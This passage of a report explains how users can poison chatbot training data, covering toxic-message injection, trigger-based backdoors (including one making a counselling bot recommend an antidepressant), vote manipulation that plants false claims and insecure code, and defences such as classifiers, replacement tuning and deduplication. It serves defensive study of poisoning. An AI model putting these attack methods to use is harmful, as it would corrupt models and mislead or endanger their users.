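| No poison, specialised test | 13.1% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| 10% specialised poison | 69.9% | 79.8% | 59.6% |

BlenderBot resisted offensive poison fairly well but gave specialised toxic replies to 69.9% of the inputs, not far below BART's 79.8%. Specialised poison may be easier to learn because chatbots already tend to agree with users. The two types of poison had different test inputs and classifiers, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, if the curated training data did protect BlenderBot, it didn't protect against every kind of harm.

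### Larger models

Published tests on larger models give the attacker more control than a hostile user has. Cheruvu and colleagues put complete context-response pairs directly into the training set, without any live conversation. Their injection rate is the share of poisoned pairs rather than poisoned threads.

LLaMA-2-Chat, a Meta model from 2023, was the most toxic of the three models after training on offensive poisoned messages, even though it had already been through safety training and has about fifty times as many parameters as BART. This doesn't show that larger models are more vulnerable, because the researchers trained only an adapter for LLaMA-2-Chat but retrained the other two models in full.

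On clean inputs, all three chatbots had response toxicity rates of about zero, even with 30% offensive poison. This is probably because the poisoned pairs came from hostile or sensitive conversations, quite unlike the friendly small talk in the rest of the training set. The models could learn to be toxic in those conversations while staying polite in small talk.

Backdoors have also worked in somewhat newer models. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B to act as counsellors. They assumed that two contributors colluded, one writing as the client and the other as the counsellor. The trigger was an expression of despair that a distressed user might well type, and the attack aimed to make the chatbot recommend a particular antidepressant.

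With 100 poisoned dialogues in the training set, the trigger worked between 8% and 19% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. With 500, it worked between 82% and 92% of the time. The chatbots made the recommendation in fewer than 0.5% of ordinary test cases, and their scores for counselling quality hardly changed.

Measured by conversation threads, the injection rate for Xia and colleagues' 500 poisoned dialogues was about 10% in the larger dataset and 17% in the smaller. They describe the dialogues as at most 0.58% of the data because they count individual exchanges, and only one exchange in each poisoned dialogue was bad. The lower figure makes the attack appear to need much less poisoned data than the ones on BART and BlenderBot. BART's backdoor reached 75% to 82% at a 10% injection rate, so these newer models were about as easy to backdoor as BART, at least for an attacker who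 could write both sides of a conversation.

In another version of the attack, which unfolded over several turns, the chatbot comforted the client, then brought up treatment, then named a drug. With 500 poisoned dialogues, it completed all three steps in 57% to 66% of test conversations.

Results from very small amounts of poison can be erratic. For *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) paired questions in African American English with toxic answers and mixed them into 15,000 ordinary training examples. On inputs in that dialect, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a toxicity score of 16.58 after training with 50 poisoned examples, 1.45 with 100, and 2.43 with 200. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the score rose from 0.96 to 4.36 to 66.1 over the same amounts.

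## How votes can teach a model false facts

Users can teach a model false facts through votes, even though votes look like safer training data than messages because users don't write the answers they vote on. A user can word a question so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, then upvote that answer whenever it appears. If the operator trains on those votes, the next model is more likely to give the false answer, possibly even to people who ask the question in an ordinary way.

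Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack on open models with 7 billion parameters in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their experiments cast doubt on three reasons they list for why developers have considered votes low-risk: honest votes should dilute hostile ones, preference tuning should change a model's tone but not its knowledge, and users can't dictate the answers. But the false claims mostly appeared in tests that offered them as one of two options, and seldom in open-ended answers.

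### Choosing among the model's own answers

Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to claim that a stock index has crashed. Ordinary questions about the index will seldom produce that claim, so the attacker will rarely have a false answer to upvote. The attacker needs a prompt that makes the model sometimes give the true answer and sometimes the false one.

According to Hillel and colleagues, the prompt should also resemble the question ordinary users will ask, so that training on one affects the answer to the other. And the model should not already give the false answer every time, because training could then do little to reinforce it.

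In the experiments, the attacker's prompts contained the false claim, and the model only had to repeat it. This gives the user back some of the control that voting seems to take away, much as Tay's repeat function did. It also leaves the false claim in the user's message, where an operator can find it.

The first step of the attack, getting the model to give the false answer, is easy with models that follow instructions well. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of 150 attempts, and Qwen 2.5-7B in about 47% of 900. Zephyr-7B-beta, the model used in most of the experiments, gave it 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text. The researchers did not train GPT-5 on any votes, so its result shows only that the first step works on a stronger model.

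The researchers also simulated the votes. A script paired the attacker's prompts with true and false answers, marked the false ones as approved, and mixed the results with ordinary preference data from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A real attacker who saw the false answer half the time would need about 400 attempts to upvote it 200 times.

### Why an answer the model is sure of teaches it little

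Hillel and colleagues mainly used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that learns from single votes. It compares the model in training, $M_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before the update, $M_0$. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the log ratio

$$d_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{M_\theta(y\mid x)}{M_0(y\mid x)}$$

is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made the answer less likely. The loss for one vote, which training tries to reduce, is

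$$1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x,y)-k(x)\,]\big)$$

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, and β is a constant (0.1 in these experiments). The term *k*(*x*) measures how far the model's answers to *x* have drifted overall from those of the frozen copy. The logistic function, σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*u*</sup>), rises from 0 to 1 as *u* increases. After an upvote, raising *d* lowers the loss, so training makes the answer more likely.

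*d* can rise only slightly if the answer is already near certain. If an answer has a probability of 0.5, that probability can at most double, which would raise *d* from 0 to about 0.69. A probability of 0.99 can only rise to 1, which would raise *d* to about 0.01.

The push from each vote shrinks as well. In the simplest case, only two answers are possible, the false one with probability *p* and the true one with probability 1 − *p*. Training moves the log-odds, *s* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the effect of a small move on the false answer's log-probability is

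$$\frac{d\log p}{ds}=1-p$$

An upvote pushes the model with a strength of 0.5 when the model gives the upvoted answer a probability of 0.5, but only 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, which is one fiftieth as strong.

An upvote pushes the model hard toward a rare answer, but the attacker seldom gets to cast one. A false answer with probability 0.01 takes a hundred attempts on average to appear. If the false answer has probability *p*, the expected push per attempt is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. Downvoting the true answer whenever it appears doubles the expected push.

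Hillel and colleagues state the condition without this derivation. The two models are identical before training, so *d* starts at zero for every prompt, and the attacker's prompts differ from others in *p*. Hillel and colleagues instead describe the attack as selecting prompts for which *d* starts near zero.

Certainty matters in another way for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. If a user preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss is

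$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x,y_w)-d_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

With only two possible answers, the difference between their log-probabilities is the log-odds or its negative, so a pair pushes equally hard at the start of training whatever *p* is. But a pair needs two different answers, and two samples from the model differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when *p* is 0.5 and about 2% when *p* is 0.99.

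### What the votes changed

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained an adapter for Zephyr-7B-beta on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. They then asked the model about the attacker's subject without using the attacker's wording. In a two-choice test, the model picked between a healthy answer and a poisoned one. In an open-ended test, the model wrote its own answer and GPT-4o judged whether it was poisoned.

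| What the votes favoured | Poisoned choices in the two-choice test | Poisoned open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

For the invented animal, the higher figure comes from prompts that ended with the question that ordinary users would ask.

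Random guessing would pick the false answer 50% of the time on a two-choice test, so the rise from 5% to 51% means the votes removed the model's preference for the right answer without teaching it to prefer the wrong one. The results of 65% and 80.7% do show a preference for the false claim, although the model already chose false financial news about a third of the time before the attack.

The insecure code fetched data from a cryptocurrency exchange without checking the site's security certificate, which would let an eavesdropper intercept it. This is the most worrying result in practice because the flaw appeared in code that the model wrote itself. General benchmark scores barely moved after any of the attacks, so developers would not have detected the attacks from those scores.

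The invented animal and the false news rarely appeared in open-ended answers. When the researchers used training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned (up to 2,000 examples), the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but few attackers could supply half of a service's votes.

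Preference tuning can teach a model new claims, though Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do, such as writing insecure code. When they put 200 poisoned examples directly into the training set, with false claims as the approved answers to plain questions, the model repeated the claims in 93% of open-ended answers and chose them in 97% of two-choice tests.

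The vote attack therefore seems to fail when the model has to apply what it learned from the attacker's prompts to ordinary questions. A likely reason is that those prompts contained the false claim, so the model learned to select the claim but not to recall it. Unlike an open-ended question, a two-choice test also shows the model the claim.

The training settings may also explain part of the gap. For the open-ended tests, the researchers used a fifth of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and three passes through the data instead of one, because the model could otherwise collapse. The two columns of the table therefore show results from models trained differently.

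The effect was much weaker under DPO. With the same prompts and poisoned outputs, the reported result was 11% in the two-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO. They don't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but either is far below the rise of 46 to 60 points under KTO. The choice of training method could therefore matter a great deal. However, DPO may have learned less from the honest votes at these settings, in which case it would be no safer than KTO for the same amount of useful learning.

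The experiments show what can happen when hostile votes reach the training set unfiltered, but the team did not test a commercial service. The operator of such a service may screen votes, ask several people to judge the same answer, or treat a thumbs up only as a reason to look at a conversation. Any of these could stop the attack before training.

### Earlier attacks on human feedback

Some operators use the votes to train a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores from that model. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a backdoor by mislabelling harmful answers to prompts that contained a trigger. They found RLHF "surprisingly robust" to the attack. This doesn't contradict *LLM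 Hypnosis*, because KTO and DPO train the chatbot on the votes without a reward model.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, attacked this kind of training using only prompts, without any votes. The hostile users looked for prompts that led a model to give toxic answers that a reward model scored highly, and added a trigger word to those prompts. When the chatbot later trained on them, the reward model's mistakenly high scores reinforced the toxic answers.

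With 1% of the prompts poisoned, Llama-2-7B had an average toxicity score of 0.254 on inputs with the trigger and 0.078 on inputs without it. Poisoning more of the prompts did not make the attack stronger, as the score with the trigger was 0.184 at 10% and 0.217 at 50%. The reward models were ready-made classifiers of toxicity or sentiment, so these results depend on the particular mistakes such classifiers make.

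### Count or share

The experiments with false financial news suggest that a busy service's many honest votes give it only weak protection against hostile ones. When poisoned examples made up 10% of the data (200 out of 2,000), the model chose the false claim 80.7% of the time, up from a baseline of 34%. When they made up 1% (100 among 10,000 clean ones), it still chose the false claim 73% of the time, so the increase over the baseline shrank by only a sixth. In the BlenderBot 3 deployment, 100 votes would have been less than 0.1% of the total.

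The reason is clearest when training goes through the data once at a fixed learning rate. A hundred poisoned votes then push the model in the same direction a hundred times, however many other votes there are. Clean votes cancel those pushes only if they push the opposite way, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that most don't, because they concern other subjects.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the effect of the number of poisoned documents more directly. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Planting it took 250 poisoned documents at every model size (100 were too few), although the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model,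 those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to an update cycle. One backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. Another made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German. It needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

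The toxicity experiments by Weeks and colleagues cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of toxic responses or on their share of each update, because every update was the same size and a higher injection rate raised both. The same problem affects other results that report only a percentage. Abbas and colleagues cite a benchmark called PoisonBench, which found a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned preference data and its effect. In a dataset of fixed size, plotting the effect against the number of poisoned examples would give a curve of the same shape.

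| Experiment | What stayed fixed | What changed | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks and colleagues, toxicity | Size of the update | Count and share together | Damage at each injection rate, for an update of that size |
| Souly and colleagues, backdoors | Number of poisoned examples | Amount of clean data | Whether clean data without the trigger dilutes a backdoor |
| Hillel and colleagues, false news | Model and subject | Numbers of poisoned and clean examples | Whether votes on other subjects dilute a false claim |
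| Chen and colleagues, poisoned prompts | Share, at 10% | Size of the dataset | Whether the same share does more damage in a larger dataset |

Chen and colleagues found no steady trend. The number of poisoned prompts grew fivefold between 4,000 and 20,000 total prompts, but their stronger attack increased toxicity more at 12,000 than at 20,000. Results at different poisoning rates were also irregular. Together, these results suggest that chance variation between training runs hid any effect of the number or share of poisoned prompts.

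The number of poisoned examples alone cannot explain the toxicity results either. With 600 toxic responses in the training data, a 1% injection rate, both chatbots were still almost always polite to polite users, yet far fewer poisoned examples planted backdoors in much larger models. The models and methods differed, but so did how much the clean data contradicted the poison. Thousands of friendly replies to friendly messages directly contradict an insulting reply to one. Honest users hardly ever type an attacker's trigger, so their conversations don't contradict the response it sets off.

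A model that imitated its training data perfectly would give each reply in a given kind of context as often as the data does. If only the attacker uses a certain trigger, every example containing it is poisoned, however large the dataset is. The attacker then needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern, which would explain why the number required stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

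One of Souly and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. They took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that already had the language-switching backdoor and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, whereas thousands of ordinary examples mixed in with the poison had not prevented the backdoor from forming. The comparison isn't exact, because the corrective examples came after the poison and training order also matters.

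The most relevant measure may therefore be the share of examples on the same subject that are poisoned. Honest users of a large service probably vote on many answers about a well-known stock index and on very few about an obscure person or company. If so, a hundred hostile votes would do more to distort the model's answers about the obscure subject. Hillel and colleagues took their clean votes from a general dataset, so they did not test how well the attack works against honest votes on the same question. Adding those votes while keeping the poisoned ones fixed would be a simple experiment, and more useful to operators than adding votes on unrelated subjects.

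An operator can reduce the number of hostile votes in the training data by sampling. If an attacker cast 100 of 200,000 votes, an operator who trained on a random 2,000 would expect to include only one of the attacker's votes, but would also discard 99% of the honest ones. Training on all 200,000 would include all 100 hostile votes, and honest votes on other subjects might do little to dilute them. This is also a reason to limit how many votes each account can contribute.

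No fixed number of poisoned examples is safe. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number needed for an 80% success rate fell from 90 to 20. An operator who raises the learning rate so that the new model learns quickly from a small batch of honest votes also makes it learn quickly from hostile ones.

### Reducing the effect of false votes during training

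Defences that change the training method are at an early stage. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose two versions of DPO to defend against an attacker who reverses up to *K* of the verdicts in a set of *N* answer pairs. They believe theirs is the first work to design DPO against deliberately chosen reversals. Earlier methods mainly dealt with random labelling errors or changes in the kind of data.

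Their analysis uses a simplified language model that represents each prompt and answer by a fixed list of numbers, ψ(*x*, *y*). For each pair, let *v* be the difference between the two lists:

$$v=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$$

The gradient of the pair's loss, which determines how the pair changes the weights, is β(σ(*u*) − 1)*v*, where *u* depends on the current weights. Reversing the verdict changes the gradient to βσ(*u*)*v*, a difference of β*v*, which does not contain *u*. The operator can therefore calculate before training starts how much reversing each verdict would matter, without knowing which verdicts are false.

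The first version, Trim-K, removes the *K* pairs for which reversing the verdict would matter most. The second keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. For Trim-K, Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can differ from the one that honest verdicts would produce, whichever *K* verdicts the attacker reverses. The limit is the sum of the information lost with the removed pairs and the effect of any false verdicts that remain. Trimming therefore loses information even when nobody has attacked the data.

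The vote attack in *LLM Hypnosis* would test this defence differently from an attack that only reverses existing verdicts, because the attacker also creates the prompts and influences the wording of both answers. A true sentence and a false one that differ in a single number might have similar representations, so the trimming could fail to remove the pair. In the simplified model, such a pair would also have less effect on training, so the attacker would need more of them.

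The guarantee for the trained model is also weaker on subjects that few honest pairs cover, because the remaining data does little to constrain the weights there. Yang and colleagues ran experiments on three public preference datasets, but their tests beyond the simplified model are preliminary and use small models. The method also requires an upper limit on the number of false verdicts, which the operator of a public chatbot can only estimate.

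## Screening messages by their content

An operator can also use a content filter to remove poisoned examples before training starts. According to *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), many documented training pipelines combine screening for harmful content with selection for quality.

The content filters tested most thoroughly on chatbots look for toxic language. They greatly reduce the damage from ordinary abuse but are less effective when the attacker rewords the messages. They offer almost no protection against a hostile user who politely teaches the chatbot something false.

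### Deleting toxic messages before training

A toxicity classifier gives each message a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator deletes the pairs whose score is above a chosen threshold. Weeks and colleagues tested this defence and two others against attacks at a 30% injection rate, in which the chatbot they had trained to be toxic wrote the hostile messages. They ran each test twice, once with the original messages and once with versions that an adaptive attacker had reworded to get past toxicity classifiers. The table shows the response toxicity rate on toxic inputs.

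| Defence | BART, original wording | BART, reworded | BlenderBot, original wording | BlenderBot, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52% | 56.80% | 40.06% | 33.78% |
| Researchers' classifier, before training | 5.86% | 36.72% | 2.22% | 15.84% |
| Perspective API, before training | 10.86% | 31.00% | 10.80% | 13.14% |
| Researchers' classifier, before training and on replies | 5.42% | 18.24% | 1.02% | 13.68% |
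| Labelling toxic examples instead of deleting them | 6.62% | 33.52% | 2.06% | 16.44% |

Filtering before training removed about nine tenths of the damage that the original messages did to BART on toxic inputs. On clean inputs, it cut BART's toxicity rate from 21.98% to zero.

These results probably overstate how well the filter works, because the researchers used the same classifier to select hostile messages for the attack, filter the training data, and score the finished chatbot's replies. The classifier caught 96.67% of the toxic messages in the attack on BART, compared with 65.9% of the toxic comments in an ordinary test set, because it had helped select the attack messages for being toxic. If the chatbot learned to imitate the toxic messages that the filter missed, the classifier would tend to miss the imitations too.

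The Perspective API results are a partial check on this. Perspective is a separate classifier, so the researchers' own classifier could detect some of the abuse that Perspective let through. BART's toxicity rate was 10.86% with Perspective as the filter, nearly twice the rate with the researchers' classifier. The rate may also have been higher because Perspective missed more of the attack. Filtering still clearly helped, since the rate without it was 60.52%.

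Both filters almost eliminated the backdoors when the attacker used the original wording. BART's triggered toxicity fell from 89.62% to 0.02% with the researchers' classifier and to 0.72% with Perspective. Weeks and colleagues suggest that backdoors are easier to stop than general abuse because a filter only has to remove enough toxic examples to break the link between the trigger and the toxic reply.

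That advantage may not carry over to larger models. In the backdoor attack, a 30% injection rate put about 7,200 toxic responses into the update. A filter with 96.67% recall would miss about 240 of them, as many as an unfiltered attack would add at a 1% injection rate. That was too few to give BART a backdoor. But Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 examples to plant a different kind of backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the same filter might not protect a model that learns from fewer examples.

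### When the attacker rewords the messages

Rewording a toxic message can lower its toxicity score while leaving the meaning much the same. A simulated attacker had no access to the operator's filter and checked the new wording against a different classifier. Keeping a filter secret therefore gives only limited protection.

With reworded messages and 30% of the threads poisoned, BART's toxicity rate on toxic inputs rose from 5.86% to 36.72% despite the researchers' filter. The filter still helped, since an unfiltered attack with the original messages had produced a similar rate, 37.80%, by poisoning only 10% of the threads.

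The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because Weeks and colleagues changed how they scored the replies. They retrained the scoring classifier on reworded messages so that it would recognise replies that imitated them, which raised its recall to 73.0%. This made the test of the filter fairer, because the same classifier no longer both filtered the data and scored the replies.

How well rewording worked depended on the attack. With the researchers' filter in place, a backdoor planted with varied messages still worked 46.56% of the time in BART, while one planted with repetitive messages worked 20.28% of the time in BART and only 2.78% in BlenderBot. In the BlenderBot test, only 16.5% of the reworded messages had got past the filter. The researchers expect better rewording to strengthen the attack, so an operator shouldn't treat 2.78% as a typical result.

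### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more toxic messages but also deletes more harmless ones. At Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.9, its recall on the attack was only 17.3%, so Weeks and colleagues used 0.5 instead.

A high threshold makes sense for a website that removes people's comments, because each mistake silences someone. An operator can use a lower threshold for training data, because a mistaken deletion loses one example and the user never notices. The operator should choose that threshold by testing on its own conversations.

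A filter's recall determines how many toxic messages get through. In the attack meant to make the chatbot generally abusive, about 18,000 of the 60,000 context-response pairs in an update were toxic, an injection rate of 30%.

| Filter | Recall on the BART attack | Toxic pairs deleted | Toxic pairs that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, threshold 0.9 | 17.3% | About 3,100 | About 14,900 |
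| Researchers' classifier, trained only on insults | 70.05% | About 12,600 | About 5,400 |
| Researchers' classifier, trained on all its categories | 96.67% | About 17,400 | About 600 |

Weeks and colleagues trained the insult-only version to test how the filter handles kinds of abuse it hasn't learned. Its recall was about 27 points lower, which let nine times as many toxic pairs through. For BlenderBot, recall fell from 95.76% to 59.76%, which would leave about 7,200 toxic pairs instead of about 760.

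The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the data that passed the insult-only filter, but their other results give a rough idea of the damage. The remaining 5,400 toxic pairs would make up about 11% of the filtered update, close to the share in an unfiltered attack at a 10% injection rate. A filter with 70% recall could therefore leave the chatbot seriously abusive after an attack of this size.

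### How much honest data a filter deletes

Weeks and colleagues do not report how many harmless messages their filters deleted, but their classifier's test results allow an estimate. On a dataset in which about a tenth of the comments were toxic, the classifier had 95.8% precision and 65.9% recall, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the harmless comments.

Suppose the classifier had the same error rates on an update with 600 toxic responses and 59,400 harmless ones. It would delete about 395 of the toxic responses and 194 of the harmless ones. Its precision would be only 67%, because toxic responses are rarer in this update than in the dataset. Still, the operator would remove about two thirds of the toxic responses and lose only about 0.3% of the harmless ones.

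A lower threshold would remove more harmless messages, and these would not be a random sample. Someone who describes being bullied may use many of the same words as a bully. If the filter deletes most such conversations, the chatbot gets little practice in responding to them. An operator should therefore count the rejected messages and also read a sample to check which subjects they cover.

The operator also has to decide which part of a pair to screen. If a user is rude in turn 4 and polite in turn 6, the pair that ends with turn 6 has a polite response but abuse in its context. Deleting every pair that contains toxic language would remove such examples. Screening only the response can miss harmful pairs, such as "I agree" after a racist message. A filter that scores the response in light of its context can handle both cases.

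### Perspective API is closing

Operators who rely on Perspective need a replacement. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, will run the service until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting new usage requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another service.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) identifies 29 papers that used Perspective API to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Once the API closes, nobody will be able to rerun those measurements with it.

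A replacement classifier will need its own threshold, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing on two different classifiers. While Perspective is still available, an operator can run both classifiers on the same batch of conversations and see where they disagree. If the operator keeps a copy of a classifier in-house, the provider also can't change or withdraw that copy between updates.

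### Screening the chatbot's replies

The operator can also apply the classifier to the finished chatbot's replies. In the version that Weeks and colleagues tested, the chatbot wrote 20 candidate replies and the classifier removed the toxic ones. If it flagged all 20, the chatbot sent the one with the lowest toxicity score.

Adding this step reduced BART's toxicity rate only from 5.86% to 5.42% when the attacker used the original wording, probably because the system still sent a reply when every candidate failed. If the classifier used the same threshold to select and score replies, a reply could count as toxic only when all 20 candidates were toxic. BART apparently gave toxic replies to some inputs almost every time. An operator could avoid sending those replies by using a fixed polite message instead.

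Screening replies helped more when the attacker had reworded the messages. BART's toxicity rate fell from 36.72% to 18.24%, and the success rate of the backdoor planted with varied messages fell from 46.56% to 13.38%. The chatbot had learned from messages that got past the filter, but many of its own replies were still recognisably toxic. BlenderBot benefited less, with its toxicity rate falling from 15.84% to 13.68%.

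This defence deletes no training data, but generating 20 replies for each one sent takes more computing power. The defence also leaves the weights poisoned, so if the operator later removes the reply filter, or uses the same model in a product without one, users will see the abuse that the filter was hiding.

### Labelling toxic examples

A different defence keeps the toxic examples but teaches the chatbot to distinguish them from clean ones. The classifier labels the response in every training pair as toxic or clean, and the operator adds that label to the context as a marker. The chatbot learns to write the kind of response that matches the marker. Once the chatbot is in use, the operator always supplies the clean marker.

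Labelling keeps all the data, but it depends on the classifier just as deletion does. A toxic message that the classifier misses gets the clean marker, so the chatbot learns it as an acceptable reply. BART's toxicity rate was 6.62% for the original wording and 33.52% for reworded messages, close to the results for deletion.

Marking toxic replies instead of deleting them also teaches the chatbot to be toxic on request, so the operator must make sure that users can't supply the marker themselves.

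### Replacing toxic replies

Cheruvu and colleagues designed their defence, Optimus, on the assumption that the classifier will make many mistakes. Optimus replaces each flagged response with a safe one, then uses preference tuning to make the chatbot favour the safe response over the toxic original.

Optimus uses a safety-trained version of LLaMA-2-Chat as its own classifier. It prompts the model with a conversation and the question of whether it is safe to write the next turn. If the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5, Optimus treats the example as toxic. This method needs no labelled training data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 90.3%, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective, the two commercial services tested.

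The commercial services had some severe weaknesses. Perspective detected 84.0% of replies that agreed with a toxic remark, but only 19.65% of those that overlooked signs of distress, compared with 36.52% for OpenAI's service. A reply that cheerfully changes the subject after someone mentions self-harm contains no abusive words, so a filter has to take the conversation into account to detect the problem.

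The table shows how each stage of Optimus affected the toxicity rate of a poisoned LLaMA-2-Chat chatbot on toxic inputs. The injection rate was 30% for the offensive attack and 10% for the specialised attack, which used the subtler kinds of harm. Except in the last row, the defences used the LLaMA-2-Chat classifier.

| Defence | Offensive replies | Specialised replies |
|---|---|---|
| No poison and no defence | 8.8% | 13.1% |
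| Poison and no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Deleting flagged examples | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Replacing flagged responses | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| Replacement and preference tuning | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| Replacement and preference tuning, with OpenAI's classifier | 15.4% | 9.7% |

Even with the best classifier, deleting flagged examples left the toxicity rate at more than half its original level. Replacing the flagged responses worked much better, although it relied on the same flags. Replacement shows the chatbot a better reply in the same kind of conversation, which probably counteracts similar poisoned examples that the filter missed, while deletion adds nothing to counteract them.

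The replacement can be a fixed apology or a reply that another model writes for the conversation. The table gives results for the model-written replies, which usually made the chatbot's answers more coherent. The fixed apology often produced slightly lower toxicity rates, but a chatbot could get a perfect score on this test by answering every hostile message with the same apology.

#### How weak the classifier can be

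Cheruvu and colleagues also weakened the classifier by reducing its recall for one of the three specialised kinds of harm and leaving the other two unchanged. With recall at 15% for biased opinions, the chatbot's overall toxicity rate was 13.6%, close to the 13.1% of a chatbot trained without poison. With recall at 15% for ignoring signs of distress, the rate was 9.8%.

The defence worked less well when the classifier missed replies that agreed with toxic remarks, the most common of the three kinds of abuse. The toxicity rate was 46%, and it was still 28.3% after the researchers raised recall to 45%. Optimus can therefore cope with a classifier that misses most of one uncommon kind of abuse, but not with one that misses most of the toxic replies in an attack.

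Optimus also did well in the dialogue-based attack with reworded messages. In the researchers' reproduction of that attack on BART, the toxicity rate on toxic inputs was 18.08% with filtering at both stages and 0.64% with Optimus. The backdoor worked 15.56% of the time with filtering at both stages and 0.04% with Optimus. However, the attacker had designed the rewording to evade toxicity classifiers, not Optimus.

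An attacker who knew more about Optimus did better. In one test, the attacker manipulated conversations so that the model writing the replacements would produce toxic ones, which would then enter the training set. This succeeded for 10.54% of the replacements. Optimus still reduced the chatbot's toxicity rate from 50.06% to 17.3%.

#### What replacement costs

For the specialised attack, fine-tuning with Optimus took 2.49 hours on two processors, compared with 1.22 hours without it. That doesn't include the time needed to write the replacements. The chatbot's perplexity on ordinary conversation rose slightly, from 5.83 to 6.11.

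A mistaken flag may also do more harm than it would with deletion. If the classifier flags an honest reply about a sensitive subject, the operator trains the chatbot to avoid that reply, whereas deletion would only lose the example. Cheruvu and colleagues measured the chatbot's usefulness on 1,000 ordinary small-talk contexts, which would rarely reveal this problem. An operator should also test whether the chatbot has become evasive when asked honest questions about abuse, illness and politics.

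### Removing near-duplicates

The operator can search for near-duplicates, which are messages that share long stretches of text, and keep only a few from each group. This method doesn't require a definition of toxicity, so it can catch a repeated false claim as easily as a repeated insult.

Limiting the number of near-identical messages in the training data should reduce an attacker's influence, because the effect of poison often depends on how many poisoned examples the model sees. If an attacker sends nearly the same message 500 times, an operator who keeps five copies discards 99% of them. To get around the limit, the attacker would have to vary the messages more, and greater variety made backdoors much weaker in BlenderBot.

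Honest users repeat one another too. Thousands of people may write "thanks" or ask what the weather is like, and these repetitions reflect what people usually say. Removing them all would make rare phrases seem more common than they are. An operator can reduce this problem by exempting very short messages from duplicate removal and allowing a limited number of copies of other messages instead of only one.

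Comparing every pair of messages quickly becomes impractical, since an update with 60,000 messages contains about 1.8 billion pairs. An operator can avoid most of these comparisons by grouping messages that share an unusual sequence of words and comparing only the messages within each group.

Weeks and colleagues did not include such a search among the defences they tested, so it is unclear how many copies an operator could allow before a backdoor formed, or how much data from honest users a strict limit would delete.

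### Flagging improbable messages

An operator can use the current chatbot to find unusual training examples. The average loss of a response is its negative log-likelihood divided by its number of tokens, so a high loss means that the chatbot assigns the response a low probability. The operator can rank the examples by loss and delete those with the highest loss. Weeks and colleagues suggest a similar test, which would use a chatbot known to be non-toxic to measure how probable each user message is.

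*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this method. The researchers poisoned a 3-billion-parameter model that sorted text into categories such as positive and negative. They used 100 poisoned examples to teach it to treat negative text as positive whenever a chosen name appeared. After two passes through the training data, deleting the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss removed half of the poison.

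The model retrained on the remaining data misclassified 35.2% of the negative texts containing the name. Without the defence, a model trained with 100 poisoned examples misclassified 92.8%. The filter lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 3.0%. To remove 50 poisoned examples from the training set of about 5,000, the operator would have deleted roughly 315 examples, about five-sixths of them unpoisoned.

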